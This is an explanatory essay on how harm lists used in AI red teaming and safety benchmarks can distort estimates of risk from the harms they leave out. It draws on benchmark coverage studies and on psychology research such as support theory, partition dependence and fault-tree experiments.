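# How naming some AI harms in red-team taxonomies and rubrics affects risk estimates for the harms left out

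## Harm lists in AI testing and how an omission can distort a risk estimate

Red teaming means trying to make an AI system behave harmfully to find its faults. The US military used the term from the 1960s for exercises that modelled Soviet behaviour, and computer security adopted it before AI developers did (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*). An AI red team may consist of specialists, paid crowdworkers or other language models. Its members send prompts to a system and adapt each new attempt to the previous responses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this lets them find worst-case behaviour that a fixed test would miss, though they may still miss important classes of risk.

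Many AI testers plan tests and sort results using a harm taxonomy, a list of harm categories, often with subcategories. Harms on the list in use are named harms, and all others are omitted harms, which together make up the catch-all category, "everything else".

The same lists underlie safety benchmarks, which give every system the same fixed set of prompts. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on their work at Microsoft, explains that benchmarks measure harms already defined, whereas a red team can find and define new kinds. A red team that keeps strictly to its list loses much of that advantage.

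### From a response to a number

A judge, who may be a person or a model, uses written criteria called a rubric to decide whether each response counts as harmful. The attack success rate is the share of red-team attempts that produced a response the judge counted as harmful.

The 12 percent rate estimates a probability that depends on which harmful requests the testers draw, the conditions under which they attack, and what they count as success. As *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains, it should therefore not be read as the chance that the system will hurt someone. A harm taxonomy usually affects both the choice of requests and the definition of success, so an omitted harm can be missing from both.

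### What existing lists contain

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, has 12 hazard categories. Five cover physical hazards, such as violent crimes and suicide, and five cover nonphysical ones, such as defamation and privacy. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice, are hazards only in some settings. The paper *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an official test with 1,000 prompts per category. Under its rubric for violent crimes, a response may describe a crime but fails if it enables, encourages or endorses one.

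*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) draws a much finer list from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. Its four levels have 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories, with 5,694 prompts spread over them. The online catalogue *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models* includes a much coarser list, the three broad risk areas that Meta used in safety checks on its Llama 2 model. It also includes a list of 20 tags from Anthropic's early red teaming. One of these, "Other", is a catch-all, but it records only that a harm fell outside the remaining categories, not what the harm was.

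Omissions are easiest to see when lists of harms are compared. Zeng and colleagues mapped three earlier benchmarks onto their 45 mid-level categories and found that HarmBench covered 12 of them, HEx-PHI 23 and SALAD-Bench 32. None of the three covered automated decision-making, such as ruling on a loan application. When Zeng and colleagues tested for it, most models made the financial decision without warning against acting on it. Calling this a harm depends on accepting regulators' and companies' documents as the standard. Even so, a developer who relied on the earlier benchmarks would not have learned of the behaviour.

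Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, made the comparison on a larger scale. They collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorted them into 24 subdomains. The average framework addressed 8 of the 24, with a range of 1 to 20, and only 7 percent mentioned risks from several AI systems interacting. The 24 subdomains come from the same literature and so omit any risk that everyone overlooked, which means true coverage (the share of possible harms that a test can detect) may well be lower than these figures suggest.

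### Four routes to a wrong estimate

An omission can lead to a wrong estimate in four ways, at different points between the test and the decision that rests on it.

Testers do not look for harms that are missing from their list. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classed 170 as testing only known risks that the designers had defined beforehand. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) mapped 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks onto the model capabilities and tendencies relevant to the EU's AI Act, and found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Other kinds of test may well cover self-replication, but a good score on the benchmarks in *Bench-2-CoP* provides no information about it. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026)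 makes the general point that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that testers were never instructed to look for.

Harmful output can also appear while a tester is looking for something else, and the grader may then not recognise it. Ghosh and colleagues instruct graders to evaluate responses "only on the basis of policy", whatever their own views. This keeps graders consistent with one another, but under the policy on specialised advice they check whether a response carries a disclaimer and ignore whether it is accurate. A wrong drug dose with a line about consulting a doctor would pass. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) audited 174 categories from 17 taxonomies, policies and safety systems and found a similar gap. Only 15 categories concerned the user's own situation, and none of those covered ongoing harm to the user by another person.

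A reader of the results then has to estimate the risk in the catch-all, if only implicitly, and may put it close to zero because nothing in the results brings the omitted harms to mind. AILuminate's overall grade, on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent, is meant to help nontechnical people decide things like whether to release or buy a system. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the underlying taxonomy was not built for assessing the risk of actual harm. A reader who sees only "Very Good" will probably not have that in mind, and many benchmarks don't state their gaps. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks they studied specify which risks they leave uncovered. Most of the direct evidence that people underestimate a catch-all comes from experiments on topics other than AI, so it is largely an inference that readers of AI test results do the same.

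The last route is arithmetic and doesn't require anyone to misjudge anything. AILuminate's overall score is the number of violating responses divided by all responses. Because each of the 12 categories has the same number of prompts, this is the average of the category rates, each with a weight of one twelfth. Social bias has a weight of zero, since MLCommons excludes hazards that show up only over longer or repeated interactions. If N is the number of named harms and O the number of omitted ones, the true total is N + O, so reporting N as the total is correct only when O is zero.

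More careful arithmetic does not get around this. Yu and colleagues propose turning benchmark results into estimates of real exposure with the formula

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence,

where prevalence is how often users make that kind of request in practice. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 percent of self-harm prompts and 95.1 percent of hate prompts, which looks like nearly the same performance. Weighted by how often such requests occur in a collection of real conversations, the figures come to about 1 and 7 unsafe responses per 100,000 queries. That is a real improvement for named harms. For an omitted harm the tester has no refusal rate to put into the formula, and often no prevalence either, so it stays at zero.

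### Gap and bias

A gap in coverage is missing information, while a bias is a shift in the estimate caused by the list itself. A test with a large gap can still truthfully report, "We found 600 harms in these 12 categories." One way to tell a gap from a bias is to hold the system and the evidence fixed and change only the list. If the estimate rises because a longer list leads testers to new harms, the rise reflects new information. If it rises only because someone has split "everything else" into five headings, the rise is bias.

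When testers do not search for a harm, or graders do not recognise it, the test results have a gap. The gap biases the risk estimate if a reader neglects the catch-all category or a total counts the omitted harms as zero. A report can have a large gap without bias if it treats the risk from omitted harms as unknown and does not present the named harms as the complete set.

Collecting more data of the same kind will not fix this problem. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish measurement error, where an observed rate differs from the quantity it is supposed to estimate, from a conceptual gap, where that quantity is itself a poor account of safety. Their deliberately silly example is a test that counts a response as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus". Such a test could be very precise and still be a poor measure of safety. Similarly, ten times as many prompts in the same 12 categories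 would narrow the error bars for those categories but add no information about the omitted harms.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical system causes 900 equally serious harms in a million conversations, 600 in named categories and 300 outside them. If the test catches every named harm and raises no false alarms, the reported total is 600, which misses a third of the harms. The developer then reasonably works on the reported categories and cuts the named harms to 60.

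| Harms per million conversations | Before the fixes | After the fixes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named harms (the reported figure) | 600 | 60 | −90% |
| Omitted harms | 300 | 300 | none |
| True total | 900 | 360 | −60% |
| Share of the true total in the report | 67% | 17% | |

The drop of 540 harms is a real improvement, but it means risk has fallen by 60 percent, not the claimed 90 percent. In general, the true fall equals the percentage cut in named harms multiplied by their original share of all harms, here 0.9 × 2/3.

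The bottom row is perhaps more troubling. The list has not changed, but the share of the harm that the report captures has fallen from two thirds to one sixth. A correction worked out before a round of fixes is therefore out of date afterwards. Someone who knew that the original report missed a third of the harm might sensibly multiply the new figure of 60 by 1.5, but that would give 90, a quarter of the true 360.

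All this assumes that the fixes don't reduce the omitted harms. Some fixes will reduce them too, for instance by making a model more cautious in general. If the omitted harms also fell by half, to 150, the true total would be 210, a fall of 77 percent, which is much closer to the reported figure. How much fixes reduce omitted harms has to be measured.

### How a list can raise an estimate

A reported figure can also be too high. Ghosh and colleagues tuned AILuminate's automatic judge to rarely pass unsafe responses, which gave it a high rate of false alarms. They think the judge probably reports more violations than there are. In the invented example, a judge that also flagged 400 harmless conversations would bring the first report to 1,000, above the true 900, even though a third of the real harms would still be missing. With 300 false alarms, the total would be correct, but only because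 the false alarms happened to equal the missed harms.

Every AILuminate prompt imitates a malicious or vulnerable user, so anyone who takes the violation rate as a rate for ordinary conversations will overestimate the named harms. Overlapping categories can also inflate the estimate. A response that endorses violence against a racial group belongs under both hate and violent crimes, so someone who estimates each category separately and adds up the results will count it twice. Readers may also give named harms more weight simply because the list spells them out.

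Even within the tests themselves, naming a harm can raise or lower the measured risk, since heavily guarded models may refuse more often when a request names a severe harm outright. Whether the overall estimate is too high or too low depends on which of these effects is larger in a given test, and readers cannot tell this from a single total.

### What a list is good for

Without a shared list of harms, two tests may measure different things. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which in one framework refers to a model leaking personal details from its training data and in another to freedom from government surveillance. A shared taxonomy with shared definitions at least makes clear what is being tested. Narrow categories can also reveal failures that averages over broad categories hide. Zeng and colleagues found that models refused hate speech more consistently than any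 other category, yet many models often complied when the hate speech targeted people's occupation or genetic information.

The other argument for lists is that testers left to themselves cover a narrower range of harms than one might hope. In the exercises that Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed, crowdworkers short of time kept returning to areas where harmful output was easy to get, so harder areas may have gone untested. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, tried to prevent this at Google DeepMind by generating a specific instruction for every attempt, which set the rule to break and sometimes the demographic group to target. Their 225 red-teamers produced 8,360 dialogues, which clustered less than those from two earlier exercises.

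Weidinger and colleagues also compared samples of these dialogues with conversations that real users had flagged for undesired behaviour. Requests for advice and recommendations were the largest group of flagged conversations, at 954 out of 3,165. Such requests made up only 20 of 3,767 dialogues from an earlier, more open-ended exercise at Anthropic, and 52 of 3,976 from STAR. Users flag many things that are merely annoying, so this is not a count of missed harms. Still, while STAR's detailed instructions spread testers more evenly over the chosen areas, the testers' dialogues were hardly any closer to what users were complaining about.

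## Why the judged chance of everything else depends on the list

A reader who sees test results for three named harms and wonders what else could go wrong has to estimate the probability of everything not on the list. Psychologists have found that such estimates change with the list, and they have two main explanations. According to support theory, the estimate depends on how much evidence a description brings to mind, while according to the ignorance-prior account, it depends on how many categories a person is thinking about. The experiments behind both explanations were about topics such as diagnoses, college majors and the weather, not AI harms.

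### Support theory

In standard probability theory an event has a single probability, however anyone describes it. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, gave up that assumption. In their theory people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different ones. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence for it that the person judging has available. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

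P(A,B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Support can come from data, such as a homicide rate, or from an impression, such as how well someone's personality fits the stereotype of an engineering student (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997, *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*). Researchers can infer support from people's probability judgments or ask for it directly, for instance by having people rate how suspicious each suspect in a crime story seems. Supports don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a new clue can make every suspect seem more suspicious at once.

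Unpacking means replacing a broad description with a list of its parts. If A1 and A2 together cover exactly the same ground as A, then in the version of the theory that Rottenstreich and Tversky published in 1997,

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2).

Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, illustrate this with Joe, who may fly to Miami this year. The hypothesis that he will go gets more support when "for business or for pleasure" is added, although it describes the same trips. Support is higher still when people judge the business trip and the pleasure trip separately and the results are added up. This pattern, in which the whole gets less support than the sum of its parts, is called subadditivity.

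A list may change the judged chance of everything else through memory, by reminding people of something they had overlooked, or through attention, by giving more weight to something they already had in mind. Attention alone seems to be enough. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, asked four groups of physicians about the same heart attack patient, with each group judging the chance of a different span of survival. The average answers added up to 164 percent, and presumably no physician had forgotten that patients can live for more than a year.

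### A worked example

Suppose a company assumes its new chatbot will cause exactly one serious incident next year, and asks a manager what kind it will be. The form lists fraud, self-harm, privacy leaks and "something else". In the manager's mind, these have support 4, 3, 3 and 3, so the judged probability of something else is 3/13, or 0.23.

A colleague then rewrites the last line as "a wrong drug dose, a deleted database, a defamatory claim or anything else". The line covers the same incidents as before, but the manager now thinks of more ways they could happen, so the line's support rises to 6 and its probability to 6/16 (0.375). The probability of fraud drops from 4/13 (0.31) to 4/16 (0.25), although the manager has learned nothing about fraud.

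Support theory doesn't settle which figure is closer to the truth. All four groups of physicians in the heart attack study gave estimates above the frequencies reported in the medical literature, so spelling out a possibility can easily push a judgment too high.

Koehler and colleagues measure the loss from packing with a discount factor, here called d, which is the support of the packed catch-all divided by the total support of its parts. For the manager it is 3/6, or 0.5. In their model the factor shrinks as the named possibility gets stronger:

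d = 1 − b × s(named), with b greater than zero.

They reason that people who already have a good candidate don't bother to go through the alternatives one by one. If the same rule held for the manager's three named harms taken together, b would be 0.05. Now suppose a red-team report raises the support for the named harms from 10 to 15. The discount factor falls to 0.25, the catch-all's support falls from 3 to 1.5, and its probability falls from 0.23 to 0.09. If the catch-all had kept its support of 3, its probability would have fallen only to 0.17. A vivid report about named harms could therefore make omitted harms seem much less likely without containing any evidence about them. This applies the model well beyond the crime suspects and college majors on which Koehler and colleagues tested it.

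The discount may be larger for some possibilities in the catch-all than for others. Brenner and Koehler estimated a separate weight for each possibility and found that the weight depended on both the possibility and the catch-all it belonged to. The manager might base the estimate for "something else" mostly on one well-publicised failure and give the other unlisted failures very little weight.

### Starting from equal shares

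According to the ignorance-prior account, people who know almost nothing start by giving each outcome they think of an equal probability, called the ignorance prior. *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Fox and Rottenstreich, 2003) uses the example of next week's weather. People who consider whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day tend to think of two outcomes, yes and no, and so start from 1/2. If they instead consider whether the hottest day will be Sunday, they tend to think of seven days and start from 1/7. Partition dependence is this tendency of judged probabilities to change with how the possibilities are divided into categories.

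People usually know something, of course. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that they start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model the result as a mix of the equal share and the support for the event. A simple way to write such a mix is

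p = w/n + (1 − w)q,

where n is the number of categories, w is the strength of the pull toward equal shares (from 0 to 1), and q is the probability the person would give without that pull.

In a taxonomy with four named harms and a catch-all, the catch-all's starting share is 1/5. Dividing the four named harms into nine narrower ones makes ten categories and lowers that share to 1/10. The catch-all still contains the same harms, so q should not change, but with q at 0.3 and w at 0.5, the judged probability falls from 0.25 to 0.20. If the five extra categories had come out of the catch-all instead, it would contain fewer harms, q should fall as well, and only part of the drop in judged probability would be bias.

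A person's starting estimate for a catch-all category depends on how many categories they have in mind, which may differ from the number on paper. A catch-all added to AIR-Bench's 4 broadest categories, for example, would start at 1/5, and one added to its 314 finest would start at 1/315. The second figure is an extreme, since presumably nobody holds 315 separate categories in mind, but a reader who has just gone through all 314 may well start lower than one who has seen only the four broadest.

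Fox and Clemen found that the bias weakens as people know more about a subject, though even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. Sonnemann and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, found a similar bias toward equal shares in market prices, where traders have money at stake. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans. Most of the judgments showed partition dependence, generally more weakly than in the original studies, but a question about share prices and a choice involving a bet on them did not.

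Starting from equal shares is reasonable in itself. Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* that people can't compute most probabilities exactly and instead draw a small number of possibilities from memory. A prior belief in equal shares then makes the estimate more stable, and it counts for more when people know less. To see how this could work, suppose someone recalls five incidents, two of them in the catch-all, and adds one imaginary incident to every category so that none is left at zero. The catch-all gets 3/10 if there are five categories and 3/15 if there are ten. Someone who recalled 500 incidents, 200 of them in the catch-all, would arrive at about 0.4 with either list. The estimate of a person with few memories therefore depends on how someone else drew up the categories.

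### Where the two explanations differ

Both explanations can be true at once. If the manager's q comes from support theory and w is 0.5, the manager gives "something else" a probability of 0.24 on the original four-line form. Splitting that line into four makes seven lines in all, and the four new lines together get 0.47, because they have both more support and a larger starting share.

The table shows other changes to the original form. For equal shares, it gives only the starting share, before any adjustment.

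| Change to the form | "Something else" under support theory | Its starting share under equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Split fraud into two kinds, with support 3 and 2 | 0.23 → 0.21 | 1/4 → 1/5 |
| Delete privacy leaks, which then count as "something else" | 0.23 → 0.39 (the two lines together had 0.46) | 1/4 → 1/3 (the two lines together had 1/2) |
| Add typical examples to "something else", still as one line | 0.23 → 0.375 | stays at 1/4 |
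| Add atypical examples, still as one line | does not fall | stays at 1/4 |

Both explanations predict the same mistake when a harm is deleted from the list. The judged chance of the catch-all rises, but by less than the deleted harm's old share, and the harms still on the list gain the difference. Experiments dating back to 1978 have tested this case with incomplete lists of failures.

Splitting a harm is a better way to tell the explanations apart. On support theory, a split changes the estimate only if it adds support, so if the two kinds of fraud had support 2 each, the total would stay at 4 and nothing would change. On the equal-shares account, the extra line changes the estimate even for someone who thinks of nothing new. Examples inside the catch-all, by contrast, can add support without adding a line. Fox and Clemen conclude that partition dependence is not fully explained by named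 events coming to mind more easily, by people being unsure what the categories cover, or by people guessing what the researcher wants. If they are right, a few examples in an "other" box will probably not undo the effect of a long list above it.

### When examples lower the estimate

Neither explanation accounts for the effect of odd examples. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) gave 162 students short descriptions. One was about Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate "some types of pets". Others judged the same event, worded as either "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets".

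The average answer across all the descriptions was 56.2 percent with no example, 57.3 with a typical one such as tarantulas, and 44.6 with an atypical one such as horses. The drop with atypical examples is a case of superadditivity, in which people give an unpacked description, one that names examples, a lower probability than the packed one. The analysis covered only seven descriptions, so the wording of one or two could have affected the averages a good deal, but Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues later found the same pattern in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*.

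Hadjichristidis and colleagues think people interpret a broad category narrowly, through its typical members, so an atypical example replaces typical ones instead of adding to them. Students might also have thought the question was about some other category, which the researchers tried to prevent by stating the alternative each time ("as opposed to loving all pets"). On the manager's form, wording the catch-all as "something else, such as a lawsuit over a plagiarised limerick" might cut its support from 3 to 1.5 and its probability from 0.23 to 0.13.

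The variety of the examples also affects the estimate. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai ran four experiments with 1,115 people. One question was whether an Italian businessman would travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". Overall, people gave higher probabilities when the examples were more varied, as in Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. Varied examples may bring more of the category to mind, or similar ones may lead people to think the question is only about Eastern Europe. If the examples in an "other" box are all cybercrimes, people might likewise give it a lower probability than if the examples were varied.

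Naming even good examples can lower the estimate. In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found across six studies that unpacking often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could already think of the details easily. They argue that a longer description is harder to take in, and that people treat this difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. Unpacking a catch-all should therefore help most when it names typical, varied harms that the reader would not have thought of.

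### How a list can block memory

Under support theory, readers can overlook omitted harms because nothing mentions them. Part-list cueing, the finding that seeing some members of a set makes the others harder to recall, would make this more likely. People who have just read the names of half the US states tend to recall fewer of the remaining ones than people who were shown no names. One explanation is that the names they have just seen keep coming to mind and interfere with recalling the rest. Another is that the list disrupts the order in which they would have searched their memory.

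Reading "fraud, self-harm, privacy leaks" could make it harder for the manager to think of a deleted database. If that lowered the support for "something else" from 3 to 2, its probability would fall from 0.23 to 0.17. The effect should be strongest for someone who has to think up harms unaided, and weaker for someone who can look them up.

It is less clear how much this affects probability judgments. Some memory research finds the opposite effect, in which one item brings closely related ones to mind, as Warsaw may bring Budapest. A named harm might then help a reader think of closely related harms that were omitted. Thinking of a possibility may also have little effect on a judgment unless the question mentions it. Hadjichristidis and colleagues had some students memorise the examples first and then answer the question with no example in it. Their average estimates were 55.1 percent after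 typical examples and 55.0 percent after atypical ones, close to the 56.2 percent average for students who had seen none. However, that experiment added possibilities to people's memory, whereas part-list cueing makes them harder to recall.

### Language models as judges

Many of the judges in red teaming are language models, and support theory, which was developed to describe human judgment, may not apply to them. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested two systems on 160 items, each with exactly three possible labels (X, Y and Z). The systems were Jev, a commercial model that answers with probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. Support theory predicts that the probabilities of the three labels will add up to more than 1 when a judge considers them one at a time, and that "either Y or Z" will seem likelier than "not X".

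Jev's three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, while Qwen's showed no such excess. Neither system gave the unpacked description a higher probability than the packed one. Packing therefore poorly explains Jev's excess, which Li and colleagues trace to a general tendency to agree with statements about single labels. This offers only limited reassurance, because every question defined all three labels and neither system had to come up with any possibilities itself. Estimating the chance of "any other harm" without definitions is a much harder task.

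### Is the shift a mistake?

Two people with the same information should give the same answer to a question even if it is worded differently for each, but a list of harms can itself be information. An expert who writes down a dozen harms presumably had some reason for choosing them, so a reader who knows little about the subject may sensibly conclude that the harms left out are less likely.

Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute to their results but doubt that it explains them fully. If asking about an outcome made it seem likelier, the judged chances of surviving and of dying should add up to more than 100 percent, but medical students put them at 78 and 21. This is fairly weak evidence, because people already know that patients either live or die, whether or not they are asked about it. The physicians who judged different spans of survival also knew that colleagues were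 judging the others. The strongest evidence comes from other experiments, in which the effect appeared even when people knew that the researchers had picked the possibility at random, so that its selection carried no information about how likely it was.

So part of the shift is a bias, and part may be a fair inference from the list. The inference is sound when whoever wrote the list chose harms for their likelihood and knew more than the reader about how likely they were. If 20 of 100 possible harms are common, and a well-informed expert lists half of the common ones and one in twenty of the rare ones, the list contains 10 common harms and 4 rare ones. A listed harm has a 71 percent chance of being common and an unlisted harm only 12 percent, so the reader is right to worry less about any particular harm that is missing.

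The catch-all still matters, because the 86 unlisted harms include 10 of the 20 common ones, as many as the list does. If the expert had picked 14 harms because they were easy to write test prompts for, regardless of how common they were, the chance of being common would be about 20 percent for listed and unlisted harms alike, so being listed would not be evidence that a harm is common.

The number of categories is usually weaker evidence of how likely a harm is than their content. An expert who divides cybercrime into five parts may think it especially likely, or may just know a lot about it.

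AI taxonomies often leave harms out for reasons that have little to do with likelihood. AIR-Bench leaves out a harm when its source regulations and policies do not mention it, which may only mean that the harm is new. AILuminate's omission of social bias reflects a limit of the test and is not evidence that chatbots rarely show it.

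## Experiments with people who judge incomplete lists of failures

Experimenters test how an omission affects judgment by removing entries from a list and comparing the answers of people who see the full list with those of people who see the shortened one. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) did this in *Fault Trees* with reasons a car might fail to start.

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers use them to estimate the risks of systems too new to have much of a track record, such as nuclear reactors in the 1970s. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) point out that somebody has to decide which branches to draw, and that experts can miss important ones. At the Browns Ferry reactor in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together.

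### A car that fails to start

The full tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a catch-all branch, "all other problems". Each named branch listed specific causes, such as lights left on for the battery branch. College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The instructions warned them that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

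| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29 students) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | |
| Starting system | 19.5% | | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | |
| Ignition | 14.4% | | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | |
| Mischief | 5.1% | | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
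| *Consistent answer for "all other problems"* | | *46.8%* | *61.1%* |

Students who saw the full tree assigned 39 percent to starting, ignition and mischief combined, and 7.8 percent to the catch-all. On a tree without those three branches, the catch-all also covered their causes, so a consistent answer for it would have been 46.8 percent, but students gave it 14 percent. Only 6 of the 39 points moved to the catch-all, and nearly all the rest went to the battery, fuel system and engine. When those three branches were removed instead, 15 of their 53 points moved to the catch-all.

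Students who saw a shortened tree seem to have answered much as if the missing branches did not exist. One shortened tree left out starting, ignition and mischief. If those three branches are removed from the answers of students who saw the full tree, and the other four are scaled up to total 100 percent, the battery gets 43.2 percent and the catch-all 12.8. Students who saw that shortened tree gave them 43.2 and 14.0. The match is looser for the other shortened tree, where the same calculation gives the catch-all 16.7 percent and the students gave it 22.7.

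The "consistent" figures come from other students' estimates, not from a count of breakdowns, so the experiment measures inconsistency rather than error. The students with the full tree may have given too much weight to faulty ignitions. If so, the shortened tree may have made the other students' estimates more accurate.

A second study had the same result and also asked people how likely a car was to fail to start for any reason. Those who saw a shortened tree judged this less likely. According to Slovic and colleagues, removing large parts of the tree made little difference to how complete people thought it was.

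These students estimated frequencies, as failures out of 100. *Support Theory* reports that the sum of people's estimates for the parts exceeds their estimate for the whole by more when they judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. Asking the students for the probability of each cause might therefore have produced a larger effect.

### Experienced mechanics

Fischhoff and colleagues also gave the task to professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The 13 who saw the full tree attributed 24.8 percent of failures to the ignition alone. Another 16 saw a tree that omitted the starting, ignition and mischief branches. They assigned 21.5 percent of failures to the catch-all branch, which should have received 44.1 percent.

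Expertise probably reduces people's insensitivity to omissions without removing it. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as laypeople, but that seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41 percent of the missing branches' share to the catch-all, while students with the same tree moved 16 percent. With only 29 mechanics, the difference could be due to chance. But in a later experiment, reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were also more accurate and less biased, though they still did not adjust completely for what was missing.

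### Three possible causes

The students may have trusted whoever drew the tree to include everything important, which would make a low estimate for the catch-all a fair inference. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, called this explanation credibility and tested it against two others:

- **Availability:** people do not think of the causes that the tree leaves out.
- **Ambiguity:** people are unsure where a cause belongs, so they count some of the missing branch's causes under a branch that is still there.

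The car tree is ambiguous about cold weather, which it lists under both the battery and the engine. If only the battery branch were missing, a driver could reasonably blame the engine for every failure on a freezing morning.

To separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the fault tree was. They isolated availability by observing which causes people came up with, and measured ambiguity by separately observing how people sorted causes into categories. They concluded that availability broadly threatens likelihood estimates, and that ambiguity adds to the problem whenever the designer of a tree cannot remove it. Credibility caused none of the underestimation, although people had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree contains.

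This weakens the defence that people are just drawing a fair inference from the list. It also suggests that a note saying "this taxonomy is not authoritative" would do little to correct readers' estimates, while clearer definitions might help somewhat. However, readers may trust an AI taxonomy from a well-known institution more than a cover story in a psychology experiment, so credibility could still matter for AI taxonomies.

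A pull toward equal shares can't explain the car results alone. On the full tree, the catch-all and the three branches due for removal make up four of seven lines, so together they start at 4/7. On the shortened tree the catch-all is one of four lines and starts at 1/4. With a pull of strength w, the judged probability should fall by

w × (4/7 − 1/4) = 0.32w.

Students who ignored everything they knew about cars (w = 1) would show a fall of only 32 points. The actual falls were 33 and 38 points, even though these students were clearly using what they knew, since those with the full tree gave the battery five times as much as mischief. Something else, presumably availability, must account for much of the effect.

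Some evidence of availability also comes from outside the laboratory. Slovic and colleagues describe a study comparing people's estimates of how many Americans die from 41 causes with the deaths reported in two newspapers. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the newspapers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. The correlation between estimated deaths and reported deaths was about 0.70. Newspapers may also follow their readers' interests, so the correlation doesn't prove that the coverage caused the errors in people's estimates.

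### Changing only the wording

Removing a branch from a fault tree changes both which causes people see and how many entries are listed. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich changed only the wording of a question, to suggest either two outcomes or many. In one study, people read part of a recommendation letter for K.T., one of 100 applicants to a company that would offer jobs to 10 of them. The median estimate of K.T.'s chances was 40 percent when the wording suggested two outcomes (an offer or no offer) and 23 percent when it directed attention to the whole pool of applicants.

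Fox and Rottenstreich also tested whether wording that suggests many outcomes lowers people's estimates whatever the question. They asked how likely it was that the warmest day of the next week would fall between Monday and Friday. Thinking of seven separate days should raise the estimate here, because the starting share goes from 1/2 to 5/7. The average did rise, from 61 to 72 percent.

The four studies that Ding and Feldman repeated were small, with between 42 and 144 people in each. The table compares effect sizes. For the judgments, the effect size is the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. For the bet, it is a similar measure for percentages. The original effect sizes are rough because Ding and Feldman had to work them out from brief published statistics.

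| Question | Original effect | Replication (603 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Will Sunday be the hottest day? | 0.55 for the first three questions together | 0.25 |
| Will a given university win a lacrosse scoring title? | | 0.15 |
| Will a given share rise more than any other in the index? | | 0.08 |
| Will the warmest day be a weekday? | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Will K.T. get a job offer? | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Take $10, or bet on the share for a possible $50? | 0.32 | 0.08, in the wrong direction |

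The weekday and job questions replicated clearly. The wording raised the average for the weekday question from 57 to 67 percent and lowered it for the job question from 60 to 48 percent. The Sunday question also replicated, but its effect was less than half the original effect for the three questions together. The lacrosse result was borderline because a rank-based test showed a difference and a test of the averages did not. Neither test showed a difference for the share price question.

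In the original bet, 23 percent of people chose the risky option when the wording suggested two outcomes, and 11 percent when it suggested many. In the replication, the figures were 21 and 24 percent, which do not differ reliably. Three of the four studies replicated in whole or in large part, and Ding and Feldman count the replication as mostly successful.

The share price question may have failed because people already had the larger number of outcomes in mind. The index contains 30 companies, and about 41 percent of the people shown each wording gave an answer within five percentage points of 1/30. In the original version of the bet, some people would actually receive what they had chosen, whereas Ding and Feldman paid everyone the same amount, so their participants had less reason to think hard.

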